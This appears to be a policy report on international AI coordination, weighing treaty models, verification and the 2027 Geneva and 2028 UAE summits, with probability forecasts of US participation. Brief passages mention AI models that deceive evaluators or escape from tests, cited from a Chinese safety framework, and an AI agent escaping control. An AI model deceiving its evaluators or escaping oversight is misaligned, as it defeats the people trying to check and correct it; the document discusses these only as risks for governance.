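| Whom to check | Mostly countries without nuclear weapons | Every country, mainly through its own reports | Mainly the United States and China |
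| Signs of cheating | Missing material, traces in samples | Gases in the atmosphere | Power use, records and satellite images |
| Reasons to join | Help with civilian nuclear technology | Funding for poorer countries, trade limits on outsiders | Possibly access to models and computing power |
| Safer alternative | Nuclear power without weapons | Substitute chemicals | None for a country that wants the most capable model |
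| US role | Proposed the agency | Pushed for the treaty | Rejects global governance of AI |

The IAEA comparison works best for the supply chain. Advanced chips, like weapons material, are hard to make and come from few places. But a bomb still needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium, whereas the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. A model's weights can also be copied and sent over the internet, so once they leak, controls on chips may come too late.

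The comparison with the IAEA is weakest on which countries would be inspected. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect countries such as Canada and Kenya but miss 90% of the computing power. To be useful, it would have to start by inspecting the two strongest countries, which the IAEA has never had to do.

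Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA and the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons both attract members by helping them use the technology peacefully. An AI agency could offer access to models in the same way. That would appeal to most countries but might not persuade the United States, because it already has the models.

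The IAEA's record is also mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons program that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and later built a bomb. But the agency made cheating slower and riskier for everyone else, and an AI agency could be worth having even if it achieved only that.

The Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has ratified, shows how a treaty can get everyone to join. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid for poorer countries to change their factories. An AI agreement could copy both measures, for instance by limiting sales of advanced chips to countries outside it. That threat would be serious only if the United States belonged to the agreement.

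International coordination on AI lacks two of the Montreal Protocol's advantages. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so their governments were not asking them to give up the business. Violations could also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists measured unexpected emissions of a banned gas and later traced much of it to eastern China. A secret training run doesn't release anything that a distant laboratory can measure.

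Many officials believe that the country with the best AI will be more powerful, whereas no country gained a military advantage by being the last to make ozone-destroying chemicals.

### The case for modest aims

One view is that governments should do what they can now and leave limits on AI for later. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the talks between the US and China to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals less likely to misread each other. Both sides can accept such steps because they don't slow either side down or change who is ahead.

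The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, similarly suggests that the US and China each build up AI safety in parallel while sharing some information about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities. Despite their rivalry, the two countries have safety work to compare. A recent Chinese safety framework recommends that developers check whether models can improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from tests, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. The framework is only guidance, but binding Chinese rules let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services.

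Modest measures may do little when they matter most. A developer under pressure from competitors can set aside a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Governments can also cite a dialogue as proof that they are dealing with the problem. But nobody has shown that refusing modest measures would make stronger ones more likely, and regular contact would probably make a later agreement easier to negotiate.

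### The case for a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that if losing control of a very capable system would endanger everyone, each side has a reason to stop, but only if the other stops too. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), a Financial Times column that ran under that title in The Irish Times, calls for the United States and China to agree on "some sort of AI disarmament treaty".

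*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a full draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extreme danger. Under the draft, countries would put their chips in declared facilities and accept continuous inspection. If inspectors could not be sure that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

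Requiring machines to be switched off is a clever way around the unfinished research on verification, because it is much easier to tell whether a machine is off than what it is computing. It would also be extremely expensive, since cloud services, medical research and ordinary business software increasingly depend on the same chips. Governments would therefore agree to it only if they were badly frightened.

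In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to restrict trade to push China toward mutual limits. The threat could work, but China already suspects that American chip controls are meant to hold it back, and more pressure could persuade it to build its own supply chain faster.

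A treaty could also successfully enforce an ineffective rule. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors might prove that a developer stayed below a computing limit without showing that the limit reduced the danger. They also warn that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever controls the verification system. Supporters reasonably answer that governments should build and test verification tools now so that they have the option of using them in a crisis.

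### The case against international rules

Opponents argue that rules would bind the United States and not China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, says regulation would do little to calm the rivalry and would probably hurt the United States more. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, drew a contrast with Cold War arms control, saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

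Sacks is largely right about limits on training today, because much of the verification research is unfinished. But his argument does not apply to every form of coordination. Countries can produce a shared scientific report without checking on each other, and a common test method is useful to the United States even if China never adopts it. A warning that an AI agent has escaped can help the country that receives it, whatever the sender's motives.

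His point about verification is also a reason to fund better verification tools. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools, according to Amodo. If Washington doesn't, its main objection to a treaty will remain true partly because of that decision.

Better verification would not address Kratsios's objection that each country should make its own rules. The best reply is probably that an accident abroad can hurt Americans, who had no vote on the rules governing the foreign developer. A government that values self-rule therefore has some reason to want a say in what other countries do, and it can usually get one only by accepting limits on itself.

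### Whether diplomacy can keep up

Some people doubt that international coordination can work because AI changes faster than governments can negotiate. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length was doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. The New Delhi and Geneva summits are sixteen months apart. If that pace held throughout, task length would double about 4.4 times between them, growing about 22-fold.

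The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The UN panel cites a range of four to seven months, which would give 5-fold to 16-fold growth. The starting point is also uncertain. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the month of the New Delhi summit, but the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Test tasks are also neater than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle there are much shorter, and that from June to October their length grew far more slowly at OpenAI than METR's trend would predict. He may be right about office work, but a hacking agent can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a model that is unreliable at work can still be dangerous.

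Even 5-fold growth between two summits is a problem for a text that names particular models or abilities. A text that sets a procedure, such as testing every new frontier model before release, is affected less because it still applies when the models change. Incident reports and shared test methods can also continue between meetings.

Numerical limits would need regular revision. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them without new ratification. An AI agreement could let governments update its thresholds in the same way every few months. But a country could then be bound by a limit it had voted against, which an American administration that objects to other countries having any say would be very reluctant to accept.

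## The summits planned for Geneva in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028

Governments will have their next chances to update what they have agreed at the summits in Geneva in June 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so his administration will decide whether the United States takes part in each. As of 6 December 2026, it does not seem to have said publicly whether it will attend either summit.

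### What Switzerland has settled

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the exhibition center where the UN held its first AI dialogue. It will run back-to-back with AI for Good, the ITU's yearly event on practical uses of AI, according to NDTV (2026). The Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Frontier risk could fit under the second, but the government hasn't singled it out.

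In August 2026 the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. She coordinates the preparations, recruits prominent participants and helps develop initiatives for the summit to launch. The budget of about 6 million francs is fairly modest compared with those of earlier summits, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). The government says that sponsors' money won't influence the agenda or the political results.

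Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said in September that he wanted the Geneva summit to produce a joint declaration that governments would develop further in the UAE a year later. Ministers had hoped to continue their work on thresholds from Seoul at the Paris summit, but did not. This time the next host will co-chair the first summit, which makes follow-through slightly more likely.

Much of this should suit the US government. Blick reported that Rösti wants as little regulation as possible and would let companies set many of their own standards. He also put attracting AI companies to Switzerland ahead of progress on international cooperation, according to cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026).

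The United States would probably also object to a Swiss draft that emphasized human rights and disinformation. In 2026 Switzerland chaired the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty countries that Trump had told his government to leave that January. Speaking for the group at the UN dialogue, Rösti said that AI must be firmly anchored in human rights and named disinformation as a threat, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*. Vice President Vance had already complained in Paris about rules against "so-called misinformation".

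The Swiss parliament may also push for a stronger text. Members from every parliamentary group have introduced a motion for a more ambitious and better-funded summit, and the cabinet has recommended that parliament accept it. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, calls in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* for independent testing and an international basis for handling extreme risks. He thinks Geneva could do for AI what Basel does for banks. American regulators sit on the Basel banking committee, whose standards have no legal force, so the United States has accepted this kind of arrangement before.

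Recent preparations have been less ambitious. On 1 December 2026 Indian and Swiss officials and researchers held a "Road to Geneva" roundtable in Bengaluru, according to Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build*. They discussed access to computing power, secure data sharing and energy-efficient data centers, subjects much closer to the New Delhi summit's agenda than to Bletchley's.

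### What the Emirates have announced

The United Arab Emirates has announced the year of its summit but apparently no city, dates or theme. The aims its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, described in February 2026 would fit almost any agenda. According to WAM, he spoke of building bridges between countries, developing joint policies on responsible use and speeding up adoption.

The Emirates have worked with both sides of the debate over AI rules. In June 2026 they strengthened their AI partnership with the United States at the Pax Silica summit, according to Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Three months later they signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing. The partnership gives Washington a commercial reason to attend the 2028 summit and the Emirates a reason to avoid a text that Washington would refuse to sign.

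### What became of the Oxford-led proposals

In January 2025 Velasco and colleagues proposed giving the summit series more structure while keeping its focus on advanced AI, but governments have adopted little of the plan. Henry de Zoete, one of the main authors, had led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and later became director of the British AI Security Institute.

| Proposal of January 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
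|---|---|
| Countries bid to host, regions take turns, and a core group chooses the host two years ahead | India's summit ended with hosts named through 2028, but without public bids or a vote |
| A core group discusses frontier AI in one track, and a wider group discusses public benefits in another | Not adopted |
| A small lasting team supports each host's own staff | Not adopted |
| The previous, current and next hosts plan together under a multi-year agenda | Hosts help one another informally, but each still sets its own agenda |
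| Summits are annual, with technical and ministerial meetings in between | The gap before Geneva is sixteen months, and the meetings are still a proposal |
| The series keeps regular contact with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes | Geneva will run beside a UN agency's event |

In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the summit series still relied on informal rules, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. They again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. They worried that growing public participation could crowd out sustained work on frontier AI. The New Delhi summit drew 300,000 people and was "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

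Progress has probably been slow partly because each reform takes some control away from the host, and only the host can adopt it. A country that has volunteered and paid for a summit has little reason to let fifteen others choose its subject.

In their 2025 plan, Velasco and colleagues suggested that only members of a core group could host summits. Their 16 suggested members included the United States, China and the EU, but not Switzerland. Yet Velasco and colleagues also recommended neutral venues, because the major AI powers are more likely to attend summits there, and Switzerland is more neutral than most of the 16.

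### Would these reforms keep the United States in?

A separate frontier track might attract the United States, which would sit with 15 other members instead of about ninety countries. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Velasco and colleagues would concentrate any political declaration on this track, which would keep out most of the language on inclusivity and the environment that the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris. But they also put "regulatory convergence" on its agenda, which is close to what Kratsios rejects, and Washington could promote its exports in the wider track and skip the frontier one. The United States would be easier to attract to a track about testing and incidents than to one about rules.

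A permanent secretariat is the reform most likely to drive the United States away, because the administration dislikes new bodies to oversee AI. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation, given its endorsement in New Delhi, while still opposing such bodies.

Velasco and colleagues recognized that formal rules could deter governments, so they proposed a small team that would grow only if the summit series needed it. The team would keep records and have no governing power, but American officials might still object if it worked from a UN office or published lists of governments that had missed their commitments. Basing it at the OECD would create a different problem, because China isn't a member.

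The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has offered to do part of the job. It plans to track what governments and companies promised at the summits, and to hold regular calls so that its partners can advise the Swiss hosts. It can do this work without government approval, but governments don't have to answer its questions.

Coordinating agendas across summits could help or hurt US participation. The United States would have a seat on a steering committee drawn from the core group, so its officials could shape a text early instead of accepting or refusing a nearly finished one. But a multi-year agenda would span an American election, and a new president might see it as the previous one's policy. In a simpler version, three successive hosts would plan together. Those hosts would now be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, so the United States would have no seat, though India and the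 Emirates have both moved closer to it on AI through Pax Silica.

Technical meetings have the best prospects, because specialists can compare test methods without endorsing a declaration. CAISI stayed in the network of institutes on roughly those terms. Under the 2025 plan, however, ministers would also attend some of these meetings and discuss an interim version of the scientific report, and the United States declined to back the report's 2026 edition. Limiting the meetings to specialists would avoid that problem. The meetings would overlap with the network's work, but they could include China, which isn't in the network. China's participation is the best reason to hold them, but also the reason most likely to worry American security officials.

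### What the record alone predicts

The United States has attended all four summits. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a forecast. If something has happened s times in n tries, the rule estimates the chance that it will happen next time as (s + 1) / (n + 2). The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of successes never produces a forecast of 100%.

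For attendance, the rule gives (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 83%. Trump's second administration has endorsed one of two declarations, which gives (1 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 50%.

| Record used | Successes | Forecast for Geneva | 90% range for the underlying chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at all summits | 4 of 4 | 83% | 55% to 99% |
| Attendance under this administration | 2 of 2 | 75% | 37% to 98% |
| Endorsement at all summits | 3 of 4 | 67% | 34% to 92% |
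| Endorsement under this administration | 1 of 2 | 50% | 14% to 86% |

The ranges are so wide that the record is weak evidence of what the United States will do. An administration inclined to endorse nearly every text could have endorsed one of two, and so could one inclined to refuse most of them. A single new case would also change the forecast considerably. The rule gives a 60% chance of US endorsement in the Emirates if the United States endorses the Geneva text, and a 40% chance if it refuses.

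Counting the summits held under Biden raises the forecast probability of US endorsement from 50% to 67%, but his officials won't be making the decision.

The rule also assumes that the chance was the same at every summit and that, before the first one, every value from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Neither assumption fits well. France and India offered very different texts, and the US government responded to the difference. The rule can't reflect what Switzerland puts in its draft or Washington's relations with the host.

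Other evidence supports somewhat higher figures. The administration took part in President Macron's November meeting and even in the UN dialogue, which it criticizes. Rösti's preference for light regulation should make his declaration easier for the United States to endorse. A reasonable guess is that the United States has about a 90% chance of attending the Geneva summit and a 60% chance of endorsing the declaration.

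### The American political calendar

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and Democrats take control in January 2027. Democrats will be able to call officials to hearings and shape budgets, but a new law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The losses will probably not much affect whether Trump endorses the Geneva text. They could matter more for CAISI, but the next budget year starts in October 2027, after the Geneva summit.

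Americans will elect Trump's successor on 7 November 2028. If the Emirates hold their summit that spring, the US delegation will represent a president with less than a year left in office. If they hold it after the election, other governments might discount the promises of an outgoing administration. They should still give technical promises some weight, because the United States stayed in the network of institutes after the presidency changed in 2025.

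The next US president takes office on 20 January 2029. A summit early that year would give Trump's successor as little time to review American policy as Trump had before the Paris summit. No host has been named for 2029. If the Swiss and Emirati hosts want the next administration to take part, they could encourage a date later in the year.

### Four paths and their early signs

The most likely path, with perhaps a 55% chance at Geneva, is that the United States does as it did in New Delhi and attends, promotes its exports and endorses a mild declaration. Early signs would be American trade announcements timed for the summit and a draft declaration built around voluntary measures. Switzerland wants ministers responsible for AI to attend instead of heads of state, according to the Swiss news site cash, so sending Kratsios would be a normal response to the invitation. Sending only a junior adviser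 would suggest that Washington didn't take the summit seriously.

There is perhaps a 30% chance that the United States will do as it did in Paris and attend the summit but refuse to sign the statement. The first evidence might come from Brussels, where EU governments authorized talks on the Paris statement ten weeks before that summit. On the same schedule, a Geneva draft would be under discussion by mid-April 2027. Reported American objections to passages on human rights, disinformation or the UN would be a warning sign, especially if those passages remained in June. The second UN dialogue, which Tanner and colleagues expect in New York in May, would show whether American officials had hardened their position on international AI governance shortly before Geneva.

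There is perhaps a 10% chance that the United States stays away from the Geneva summit. The cause might have nothing to do with AI, as when it boycotted the G20 summit in South Africa, so a trade or diplomatic dispute with Switzerland would be a warning sign. The damage would depend largely on CAISI. If its staff kept running joint tests with other institutes, the United States would lose influence over the declaration, but the technical work would continue. If CAISI also left the network, or lost its testing role to the agencies that now lead early access to new models, little American participation would remain.

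The remaining 5% is the probability that the United States seeks specific commitments on frontier risk. This would probably take a frightening incident or a new president, so it is more likely after January 2029 than at Geneva. The clearest sign would be a draft text written by the US government. Other signs would be a law giving CAISI a lasting mandate to work with foreign institutes, and progress with China on which AI incidents to report, since other countries could adopt the same definition.
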